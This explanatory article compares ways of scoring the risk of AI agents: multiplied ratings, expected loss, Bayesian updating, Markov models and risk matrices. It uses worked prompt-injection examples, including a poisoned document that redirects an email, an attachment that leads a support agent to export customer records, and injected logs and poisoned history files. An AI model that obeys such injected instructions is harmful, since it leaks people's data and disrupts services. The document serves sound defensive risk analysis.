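# Scoring the risk of AI agents: the product of probability, impact and exposure compared with Bayesian and Markov decision models

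## What should a risk score for an AI agent tell you?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as databases, email or code. An organisation that deploys one has to judge how much harm it might do, and often expresses this as a risk score, a number or grade that combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The most common kind is the product score, calculated by rating or estimating a probability, an impact and some measure of exposure, then multiplying them.

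*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) proposes a product score for agents. Two other papers propose methods intended to be more rigorous. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) calculates a composite score, finishing with Bayesian aggregation and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times to show how much the result varies. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses software that learns a Markov decision process (a model of an agent's states and choices) while the agent runs, and computes the chance of failure from it. Whether the added rigour is worth the extra effort depends on what the score is for.

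### Agents, tools and prompt injection

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore's GovTech agency, divides a single agent into four components: the language model, the tools, the instructions that define its role, and a memory. The tools account for most of the difference in risk between an agent and a chatbot. Someone who tricks an agent can make it send the customer list to a stranger, whereas a tricked chatbot only writes a bad reply.

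The most important attack here is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement, but the retrieved document contains an instruction to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. The agent reads the user's words and the attacker's words as the same kind of text, and may act on both. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) compares this to code injection in ordinary software, and holds that existing defences make prompt injection less likely to succeed but don't rule it out.

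Testers measure how vulnerable an agent is by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks that Du and colleagues used, their defence cut the average rate from 38.7% to 16.5%; on the other three, it cut the rate to 1.4% or less. This spread is a reason not to treat the rate as a fixed property of an agent. DTap's attacks came from an automated attacker rather than fixed templates, and the model under test was also different (GPT-5.4 on DTap, GPT-4.1 on the others).

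### Three decisions

A security team may use a risk score to decide which of an agent's weaknesses to fix first, whether to deploy the agent, or whether to stop it during a run. A score that is good enough for one of these decisions can be useless for another.

Risk scores can help a team decide which of an agent's risks to fix first, but the team also needs to know how much each fix would reduce the risk. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards* (1971) used risk scores to set priorities for corrective effort, and Zambare and colleagues do the same for threats to a network-monitoring agent. The Navy document also has a second formula, which weighs the cost and effectiveness of a proposed correction against the score. Van hamme and colleagues studied a personal assistant that also answers support email for a small booking business. In one scenario,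 a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the agent queries other customers' records and sends them out. They rated this risk very high, a 9. Running the agent's code in a container without network access left it at 9, because the agent could still send the records by email. An allow-list of recipients, together with a filter on links in the agent's output, reduced it to 3. A team could use the first score to identify the leak as a priority, but would have to score the agent again with each fix in place to choose between the container and the allow-list.

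Whoever decides whether to deploy an agent needs to know the size of its risk, to compare it with the agent's benefits or with a limit. Khoo and colleagues rate impact and likelihood on five-point scales and compare both with thresholds that the organisation sets. In their worked example, the risk that a malicious website injects instructions into a research agent scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, against thresholds of 3 and 4, so the developers must add controls. The organisation then judges whether the residual risk, which remains after the controls, is acceptable. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, list four possible responses to a risk: avoid it, transfer it, reduce it or accept it. A rating first falls short when the organisation considers transfer, because an insurer quotes a premium in money, which cannot be compared with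 a score on a five-point scale.

Whether to stop a running agent depends on what has happened in that run, because harm can build up from steps that are each permitted. In an example from Du and colleagues, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down. They propose adding up risk over the run and comparing the total with a threshold. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a forecast instead. When an agent is about to leave a kitchen with the stove on, its model estimates a 0.86 probability of staying safe, below the 0.9 the rule requires, so the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) can respond more strongly, by pausing the agent, rolling back its actions or escalating to a person. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) explains that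 such monitors are needed because tests before release leave a gap once a system adapts in the field. An annual score can't fill that gap because it doesn't change during a run, even when the agent opens a poisoned attachment.

### Expected loss, and an example agent

A hypothetical customer-support agent reads incoming email, looks up accounts in a customer database and sends replies. Its figures are invented for easy arithmetic, and the closest published example is the support-email case in *MATRA*. The agent reads 1,000 emails a day. One email in 10,000 carries an injection aimed at exporting customer records, so the agent reads 36.5 such emails a year. The probability that it complies with an injection is 0.02. Each export costs $400,000.

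How large is the risk? The usual starting point is the expected loss, the average loss over a period with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let *N* be the number of opportunities for harm in the period, *p* the probability that one opportunity ends in harm, and *L* the average loss when it does. One opportunity costs *L* on average with probability *p*, and nothing with probability 1 − *p*, so its average cost is *p* × *L*. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, and adding up *N* opportunities gives

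expected loss = *N* × *p* × *L*.

For the example agent this is 36.5 × 0.02 × $400,000 = $292,000 a year. The formula holds even if the opportunities are not independent of one another. If *N* is uncertain, its average can replace it, provided that the agent is not more likely to comply, and an export does not cost more, in busy years.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), an established cybersecurity method, uses the same three factors. CIS's *FAIR* describes it as starting from the number of attempts, the percentage of attempts that turn into losses, and the size of the loss. The first reason these factors can be multiplied is that they are quantities with units. Attempts per year, times exports per attempt, times dollars per export, gives dollars per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of a university textbook, gets euros per year in the same way. Ratings from 1 to 5 have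 no units, so their product is not an amount of anything.

The probability must also refer to the same kind of event that *N* counts. In the example, 0.02 is the chance that the agent complies with an injected email. Multiplying it by all 365,000 of the year's emails gives 7,300 exports and a loss of $2.92 billion, which is ten thousand times too high. An attack success rate is conditional on an attack, so it must be multiplied by the number of attacks, and few organisations have a good count of those.

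Often *p* is itself a product of probabilities, and multiplying them this way assumes they are independent. Suppose a filter misses one injection in ten and a later approval step also misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, both fail in one case in a hundred. If the same injections get past both, both fail in one case in ten. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* that independence is hard to assume in many agent applications. They compute upper bounds on the chance of a policy violation that hold whatever the correlation.

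Finally, the loss must be the average over cases in which harm occurs, which can differ from the average over all attempts. Suppose half the injections ask for a small export that would cost $100,000 and half for a large one that would cost $700,000. If every attempt succeeded, the average loss would still be $400,000. But if the agent complies with 3% of the small requests and 1% of the large ones, the average successful export costs only $250,000, and the expected annual loss is $182,500. Using the $400,000 average would overstate the annual loss by 60%.

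Even a valid expected loss doesn't show how likely losses of different sizes are. If the emails are independent, the number of exports in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean 36.5 × 0.02 = 0.73. The chance of no export is e^(−0.73), or about 48%, so the chance of at least one is about 52%. The chance of exactly one is 35%, and of two or more, 17%. The expected loss is $292,000, but no single year costs that amount. A second agent could have the same expected loss with a very different spread of losses. With probability 0.02, the year's attackers have a phrasing that always works, and otherwise nothing works. The chance of any export is then only about 2%, but a bad year costs around $14.6 million. A firm that could easily absorb the first agent's losses might not survive such a year.

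Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found "probability times consequence" misleading as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They asked instead what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Their answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, from which they draw a curve showing the chance that damage reaches each level. Expected loss is the mean of the distribution that curve describes. The FAIR Institute, in *FAIR Model* (2025), likewise calls for uncertainty in both the inputs and the outputs of a risk model. When deciding whether to deploy an agent, it seems right to weigh the expected loss against the agent's yearly benefit and to assess the chance of a ruinous year separately.

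### What "exposure" means

Practitioners use "exposure", the third factor of a product score, to mean different things, which causes trouble. In safety engineering, it means the opportunity for harm. *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk*, a paper from the chemical company ICI, describes an index of fatalities per fixed number of man-hours of exposure in an occupation, where the hours measure how long people are in a position to be hurt. From here on, exposure has this sense and means the number of opportunities for harm in a period. For the example agent, it is the 36.5 injected emails a year.

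Security writers more often use "exposure" to mean ease of attack. The *E* in Zambare and colleagues' formula stands for exploitability, which covers system exposure, access requirements and attack complexity. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses a related factor, "residual exposure", which ranges from 0 to 1 and represents what active controls leave open. In banking and insurance, exposure is usually the amount at stake. In that sense, the support agent's exposure would be the number of customer records it can reach.

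All three affect the risk, and the expected-loss formula includes each one: opportunities in *N*, ease of attack in *p*, and assets at stake in *L*. Counting one of them twice makes the score wrong. Suppose a filter stops half of all injections, and testers measured the 0.02 with the filter on. An analyst who then multiplies by a residual exposure of 0.5 to credit the filter reports $146,000, half the true figure. *A Policy Algebra* keeps likelihood, impact, controls and residual exposure separate because people often combine them incorrectly. Multiplying by its residual exposure factor is correct only if the likelihood describes the agent before the controls act.

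### Scales, Bayes' rule, Markov models and calibration

An ordinal scale ranks items but doesn't measure the distances or ratios between them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's potential for harm from 1 to 10, with 1 for looking up information, 5 for recommendations that a human decision-maker uses, and 10 for writing directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Most people would agree that the 10 is worse than the 5, but the scale doesn't show that it is twice as bad, since the labels 1, 5 and 50 would preserve the same order. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, so $400,000 is twice $200,000 in any currency. Multiplication relies on such ratios, which an ordinal scale lacks. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis makes much the same distinction between assessments that produce adjectives and analyses that produce a probability distribution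 of outcomes.

Bayes' rule updates a prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before seeing some data, to a posterior, which takes the data into account. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a team gives even odds that a new filter works. The agent would comply with 2% of injections if the filter works and 20% if it doesn't. The agent then resists ten test injections in a row. The probability of that result is 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82, if the filter works and 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, if it doesn't. The posterior probability that the filter works is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.11), or 88%, which leaves a 12% chance that it doesn't. The team's estimate of the compliance rate falls from 11% to about 4%. Kaplan and Garrick would apply the rule even to scenarios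 nobody has thought of, because the fact that none of them has happened yet is also evidence.

A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. Suppose a coding agent tests each change on a live system. Each test has a 70% chance of passing, which ends the task, a 25% chance of failing, after which the agent tries again, and a 5% chance of deleting live data. The chance *x* of ever deleting data satisfies *x* = 0.05 + 0.25*x*, so *x* is 6.7%. This is higher than the 5% for a single attempt because the agent can try again. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices, so the next state depends on both the present state and the action taken. For an agent, Koohestani treats tool calls as the actions. If the coding agent can also test on a copy, where deletion is impossible, the risk ranges from zero if it always uses the copy to 6.7% if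 it never does. The risk is 3.4% if the agent picks between the two at random each time. Computing such figures from a Markov model is called probabilistic model checking, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes as a way to quantify the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Because these models use only the present state, they can leave out relevant history. An agent that read a poisoned email three steps ago is in more danger than one that did not, but the model won't reflect the difference unless the state records it.

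Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, or the process of adjusting a model's numbers to achieve it. Kaplan and Garrick explain the idea with a lottery basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, where a confidence of 0.632 is the confidence you have that a blind draw will give number 632 or lower. By the same standard, if a monitor gives a 5% chance of failure for each of 1,000 runs, about 50 should fail, and if 200 do, the monitor is badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated monitor can still be useless for choosing which run to stop, for example if it gives 5% for every run in a fleet where 5% of runs fail. Calibration also takes a long time to check for rare harms. Even if every figure for the example agent is right, there is a 48% chance that its first year passes without an export, so a year without one gives its owner little evidence about whether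 $292,000 was the right number.

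## How does multiplying probability, impact and exposure score an agent?

Most product scores avoid the need to count attacks by using ratings instead of measured quantities. Zambare and colleagues do this for a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, explains anomalies, and suggests or carries out fixes. They score each threat to the agent as

*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*.

*P* is how likely the threat is to occur, in normal operation or under attack. *I* is how serious the consequences would be. *E* is exploitability, or how easy an attack is given the system's exposure, the access required and the attack's complexity. Raters judge each factor to be low, medium or high, which count as 1, 2 and 3. The scale doesn't define how likely a threat must be to count as medium, or how serious its consequences must be.

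They identify the threats with MAESTRO, a threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance that divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Each threat has a primary layer and a list of other layers it could spread to. The layers aren't in the formula and affect a score only because the raters considered a threat's spread when choosing their ratings. This leaves a lot to judgement, and the paper's two tables of threats give different primary layers for four of the ten threats. For example, one table places supply chain compromise in security and compliance, and the other in data operations.

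| Threat | What the attacker does | *P* | *I* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | Floods the agent with data until it slows down | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | Corrupts the model's step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Planning and reasoning exploitation | Shapes what the agent observes so that it plans badly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Uses one agent to mislead others, for example through shared memory | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
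| Input-induced behaviour manipulation | Alters instructions or inputs to redirect the agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Memory and context manipulation | Falsifies the agent's record of past events | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Critical system interaction | Makes the agent misuse a tool, such as a firewall | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Supply chain compromise | Plants a flaw in a plugin, library or model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
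| Goal manipulation | Gradually shifts the agent's objectives | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Adds false information to the agent's reference data | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

### How well the scores separate the threats

Three ratings on each of three factors give 27 combinations but only ten distinct products, because different combinations often give the same product. Six of them give 6. The ten threats in the table take only the four highest values (9, 12, 18 and 27). To illustrate the scale, Zambare and colleagues describe a score of 8 as deserving moderate consideration and a score of 9 as high priority. By that standard, every threat in the table is high priority, including the two with the lowest score. A team with time to fix three threats would start with resource exhaustion, then have to choose two of the three threats tied for second.

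The ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood and exploitability, because nine of the ten threats rate high on impact. Ranking them by *P* × *E* alone moves only input-induced behaviour manipulation, which rises to join the three threats that score 18.

*P* and *E* overlap. *P* is the likelihood that a threat occurs under attack, which depends partly on how easy the attack is, and *E* measures that ease again. If an attack becomes much easier, a rater who follows both definitions could raise *P* and *E* from 1 to 3, which multiplies the score by nine. The same change in impact would only triple it. The overlap would disappear if *P* covered only how often attackers try and *E* only how often they succeed, much like *N* and *p* in the expected-loss formula, but the definitions don't make that distinction. If they did, the ratings for goal manipulation would mean that attackers often attempt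 it and rarely succeed, and the paper gives no evidence about either.

### Two attack tests

Zambare and colleagues attacked their own prototype in two ways. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second, in five iterations. The agent's dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, and during the attack the gap grew to more than 13 seconds. (Elsewhere they describe the slowdown as about thirteenfold, which these figures don't support.)

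To poison the knowledge base, the researchers inserted 20 false records of severe attacks into the file where the agent keeps its history. The agent uses this history to decide how long to capture traffic. With clean records it chose a reasonable duration, such as 34 seconds, but with the false ones it captured traffic for much longer, producing a huge file that slowed detection and used up processor time and memory. The poisoning therefore also caused resource exhaustion, a second threat from the table.

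The paper counts both risks as "validated". The tests show that the attacks are feasible and give some idea of the damage, but they don't show how probable the attacks are. The researchers launched the attacks themselves, so the tests don't measure how often outsiders would try, and a handful of runs under one set of conditions is too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The poisoning test also began with the attacker already able to edit the history file, so it didn't test getting that access, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

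The tests also don't support the ranking. They cover the threat with the highest score and one of the two with the lowest, and both attacks worked. The paper calls knowledge base poisoning a "low-effort, high-impact attack" but rates its exploitability as low. The access the attacker needs could justify that rating. If exploitability were high, as "low-effort" suggests, the attack would score 27 and tie for first place.

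### Other formulas

MAESTRO can be used without this product. In the *MAESTRO Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide for the same threat model, raters look up the level of risk in a grid with four levels of severity and four of likelihood. Likelihood depends on the skill an attacker would need and the number of controls that would have to fail. Ease of attack therefore affects the level only once, through likelihood, and the separate ratings for the route and complexity of the attack only break ties between threats at the same level. To account for fixes, the rater then converts the level to a number, from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and multiplies it by 1 minus the degree to which the fix is implemented. A critical risk with a partial fix scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, the same as an untreated medium risk. A complete fix brings the score to zero, although, according to the guide, some risk may remain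 if the fix rests on assumptions that later fail.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) assesses four protocols through which agents communicate with tools and with one another. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3, and uses the product only to look up a category: 1 and 2 are low risk, 3 and 4 are medium, and 6 and 9 are high. Each category covers three of the nine possible combinations, and a grid that assigned the categories directly, without numbers, would give the same results. This use of multiplication is safer because it doesn't assume that a 6 is twice as bad as a 3. The paper also gives a written reason for every rating, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see which assumption to dispute. That isn't possible with the ratings for the network-monitoring agent.

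In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the chip-maker NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, on a scale from 1 to 64. Likelihood is a frequency rating from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two ratings, for how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Observability is the sum of ratings for how hard the fault is to detect and to predict. Each of these four ratings can be 0.5, 1 or 2, so severity and observability each run from 1 to 4. The framework's template shows a disinformation risk falling from 49 to 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output.

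No combination of the published ratings gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and the three controls can reduce that to 5 only if the frequency rating drops from 4, "high probability", to 1, "very low probability". Most of the improvement would then depend on how well the prompt filter works, which a developer could test. Simkin and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure for any single risk and find comparisons between risks more useful. A decision to deploy also needs a limit on acceptable risk, which companies seldom set clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks, and every one scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

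*Recursive Governance* has a score for banks that leaves out probability altogether:

*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and up to 5 for each tool that can take irreversible actions, with a cap of 20. The result places the agent in one of three tiers of oversight, with Tier 1 starting at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2. The score has no term for likelihood, so it measures how much harm an agent could do. This makes it a sensible basis for deciding how closely to supervise the agent, but it can't show whether a new filter has made the agent safer.

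The cap prevents an agent with many harmless tools from looking dangerous. A document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, where a simple sum would give 32. Adding tools can still raise some agents' tier, although the paper claims to prove that the number of tools alone never can. An agent with impact 4, autonomy 4 and no tools scores 9.6, in Tier 3. Adding 40 read-only tools raises it to 17.6, in Tier 2.

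### OWASP's vulnerability score

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

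uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

Ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to self-modify, each score 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The rationale for the uplift is that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. A database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

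In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, which is 1.3 below the maximum of 10, and the factors add up to 8. The uplift is therefore 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0, which gives an AIVSS score of 9.7. In another example, the score rises from 9.4 to 9.9. Because the uplift fills only part of the gap below 10, serious flaws get similar scores near the top of the scale. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same severity band as equal and never to average them, because the distances between scores have no fixed meaning.

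The mitigation factor is harder to defend. It is 1 for weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. Strong mitigation lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, which is in the medium band, so no strongly mitigated flaw can rate high or critical. But even the best defence can't remove more than a third of the score. OWASP justifies this floor by saying that agents behave in ways no tested control can fully anticipate, and it describes 0.67 as provisional, to be revised as organisations report data.

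### Scoring the example agent

Zambare and colleagues' formula scores the customer-support agent by multiplying likelihood (*P*), impact (*I*) and exploitability (*E*). Only one email in 10,000 carries an injection, so *P* is low, or 1. An export of customer records costs $400,000, so *I* is high, or 3. *E* is also 3, because the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and communicates with the outside world. According to a rule of thumb from the researcher Simon Willison, cited in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an agent that does all three can leak the data after a single injected prompt. The score is therefore 1 × 3 × 3 = 9.

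Another analyst with the same facts could reach a different score, because the definition of *P* doesn't specify a time period or which event to rate. The chance that the agent exports records at least once in a year is about 52%, which sounds like a medium likelihood and gives a score of 18. The chance that at least one injected email arrives in a year is almost 100%, which gives 27. The three scores span the whole range of the published table.

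The other methods can score the agent too if we also assume that nobody approves its replies, that a leak is permanent, immediate, hard to detect and unpredictable, and that the flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7. For AIVSS, we assume that autonomy, natural-language control and unpredictable behaviour each score 1, that tools, context and opacity each score 0.5, and that the other factors score 0.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
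|---|---|---|
| Zambare and colleagues | 1 × 3 × 3 | 9 out of 27 |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | 1 × 3 | 3, medium |
| Simkin and colleagues | 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) | 12 out of 64 |
| *Recursive Governance* | 0.6 × (8 × 5) + 0.4 × 6 | 26.4, Tier 2 |
| *MAESTRO Risk Scoring Methodology* | High severity, likely | Critical |
| OWASP (AIVSS) | 8.7 + (1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97) | 9.3, critical |

The results range from medium to critical, mostly because the methods estimate likelihood differently. The first three calculations use the low share of emails that carry an injection. The MAESTRO guide bases likelihood on how easy the attack is, and prompt injection takes little skill. Under that guide, the organisation would have to block the agent's deployment until it had a fix. In *Recursive Governance*, the impact rating is a judgement, and a rating of 9 instead of 8 would give the agent a score of 29.4 and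 move it to Tier 1.

A fix can reduce the expected loss by a much larger proportion than it reduces these scores. If a new filter stops 99% of the injections that would otherwise succeed, the expected loss falls from $292,000 a year to $2,920. The AIVSS score falls from 9.3 to 6.2 if OWASP's strong-mitigation factor applies. Under Zambare and colleagues' formula, the score falls to 6 or 3, depending on whether the rater now considers exploitability medium or low.

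Suppose the business grows and the agent reads 3,000 emails a day instead of 1,000. It meets 109.5 injections a year instead of 36.5, and the expected loss triples to $876,000. The product score stays at 9, because the share of emails with an injection is the same, each export costs the same and the attack is no easier. The "system exposure" within *E* covers how easily an attacker can reach the agent, not how many attacks arrive. If the analyst had rated *P* as the chance of at least one export in a year, the score might change, because that chance rises from 52% to about 89%, which could move *P* from medium to high and the score from 18 to 27. If *P* were the chance that at least one injected email arrives, the score would stay at 27, the maximum.

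## When does multiplying ratings rank risks wrongly?

A team that only wants to know which threat to fix first needs larger risks to get larger scores, but the scores don't have to be in dollars. Multiplying ratings can't guarantee the right order, because the order can depend on which numbers stand for "low", "medium" and "high".

Suppose an analyst rates one threat high for probability, high for impact and low for exposure, and rates another medium for all three. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the first threat scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 and the second scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Changing the numbers to 1, 3 and 4 keeps the ratings in the same order, but the first threat now scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 and the second scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The team would now fix the second threat first, even though the analyst's ratings haven't changed.

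Krisper points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but find it plausible once numbers replace the words, even though the numbers are only names for the categories.

If one threat rates at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, it will get the higher score with any positive labels in the right order. The choice of labels can change the ranking when one threat rates higher on one factor and lower on another. In Zambare and colleagues' table, the labels 1, 2 and 5 would keep the top four threats on top but move the two in last place above the four that scored 12.

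The decision to multiply is often arbitrary. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found that users most often multiply the two ratings, without any guidance to do so. He gives an example from the US Army, which rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall describes the results as products, but the published values are weighted sums. A catastrophe that almost never happens gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, and a likely event with marginal consequences gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. Multiplying the ratings would give 4 and 6, which reverses the order. Including the weights in the product wouldn't change that, because they would scale every score by the same 0.24.

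### Adding logarithms

A product of real quantities doesn't have this problem, because a change of units leaves the order alone. Ratings can work in a similar way if each step stands for the same multiple, such as ten times the probability or ten times the loss. Such a rating is a rounded logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(*N* × *p* × *L*) = log *N* + log *p* + log *L*.

For the example agent, with 36.5 injections a year, a 0.02 chance of compliance and a $400,000 loss, the base-10 logarithms are 1.562, −1.699 and 5.602. Their sum is 5.465, the logarithm of $292,000. Rounding them to whole ratings gives 2 − 2 + 6 = 6, or $1 million, which is more than three times too high. In the worst case, rounding three numbers can put the total off by one and a half steps, a factor of about 32. Rounding therefore can't reverse the order of two risks that are more than a thousand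 times apart.

Multiplying ratings is a mistake when each additional point represents a tenfold increase. Suppose one threat rates 1 for frequency and 5 for loss, and another rates 2 and 3. Adding the ratings gives 6 and 5, which correctly makes the first risk ten times larger. Multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which wrongly ranks the first risk below the second.

Car makers already add ratings instead of multiplying them. Under ISO 26262, a vehicle safety standard, they rate a hazard's severity, its exposure (how often the car is in the dangerous situation) and how well the driver can control it. The sum of the ratings determines how strict the safety requirements are. Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic and criticizes the boundaries between ratings. One exposure class covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers "once a month or more often", so it is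 unclear where six times a year belongs. He estimates that dropping from the strictest level of requirements to the one below halves the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a reason to argue for the lower rating.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent ranking

A risk matrix, like the one in the MAESTRO guide, is a grid of likelihood and severity, with cells often coloured by priority. A two-factor product score works like such a grid, so it has the same faults. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

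One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. If a matrix divides probability into equal thirds, an agent that complies with 2% of injections and one that complies with 30% both rate low. If their other figures match the example agent's, the first has an expected loss of $292,000 a year and the second $4.38 million.

A matrix can also put the smaller risk first. Krisper retells Cox's example of two faults, one that leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and one that leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as "frequent", the top category. The one-ounce leak rates medium because the amount is negligible, while the ten-pound leak rates high. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so the small leak's rating is no higher for happening 840 times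 as often. An agent that makes small mistakes thousands of times a day could be underrated in the same way.

Cox also worked out what a matrix needs to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, taking probability and impact as numbers from 0 to 1 and risk as their product:

- Weak consistency: every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom category.
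- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and impact can't move a risk from the bottom category to the top without passing through one in the middle.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories.

No grid can meet the last condition for every category. Risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a lower probability can offset a higher impact, but the edges of the cells are straight lines parallel to the axes. The curve therefore cuts through cells, and each cell it cuts contains risks both larger and smaller than those on the curve.

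For a three-by-three grid with three categories, only one arrangement meets the conditions. In that arrangement, a risk is low if either rating is low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If each rating's 0-to-1 scale is split into equal thirds, the largest possible low risk is 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 and the smallest possible high risk is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, so every high risk is larger than every low one. But the smallest medium risk is 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11, so a medium risk can be a third the size of a low one. A team that only wants to pick out the worst threats and set aside the mildest could accept that overlap.

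The categories that Anbiaee and colleagues use for agent protocols fail the betweenness condition. A threat with low likelihood and medium impact scores 1 × 2 = 2, which they class as low. If its likelihood and impact are both near the top of those ranges, a slight rise in each makes the score 2 × 3 = 6, which is high. Cox's arrangement avoids this jump, but it would rate the example agent's risk as low because injections are rare, however much an export of customer records costs.

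### When the severe hazards are the rare ones

Matrices perform worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example, in which

frequency = *z* − severity.

The matrix rates severity and frequency as either low or high. A hazard is a low risk if both ratings are low, a high risk if both are high, and a medium risk if they differ. Suppose each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and any value above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35. Both ratings are low, so it is a low risk, and its size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05, so it is a medium risk, but its size is only 0.035. Every medium risk in this example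 is below 0.125, and every low risk is at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two categories wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin, since that would get half of them right on average.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, because organisations work hard to make serious hazards rare. They tested the problem on 12 infections that a blood transfusion can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was −0.81, which is easily negative enough to cause ranking errors. Yet the matrix didn't put any of the 12 in the wrong category relative to the others, although its low category included risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. The researchers found errors only when they added four invented hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but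 rated a real infection with a risk of 3 as low.

This was a fairly easy test for multiplied ratings, because the researchers assigned the severities themselves, in powers of ten, and most of the frequency categories were also ten times apart. Both axes were therefore logarithmic, which suits a product of two quantities much better than equal thirds do. The researchers conclude that organisations can keep using matrices to inform decisions, but shouldn't base decisions on them alone.

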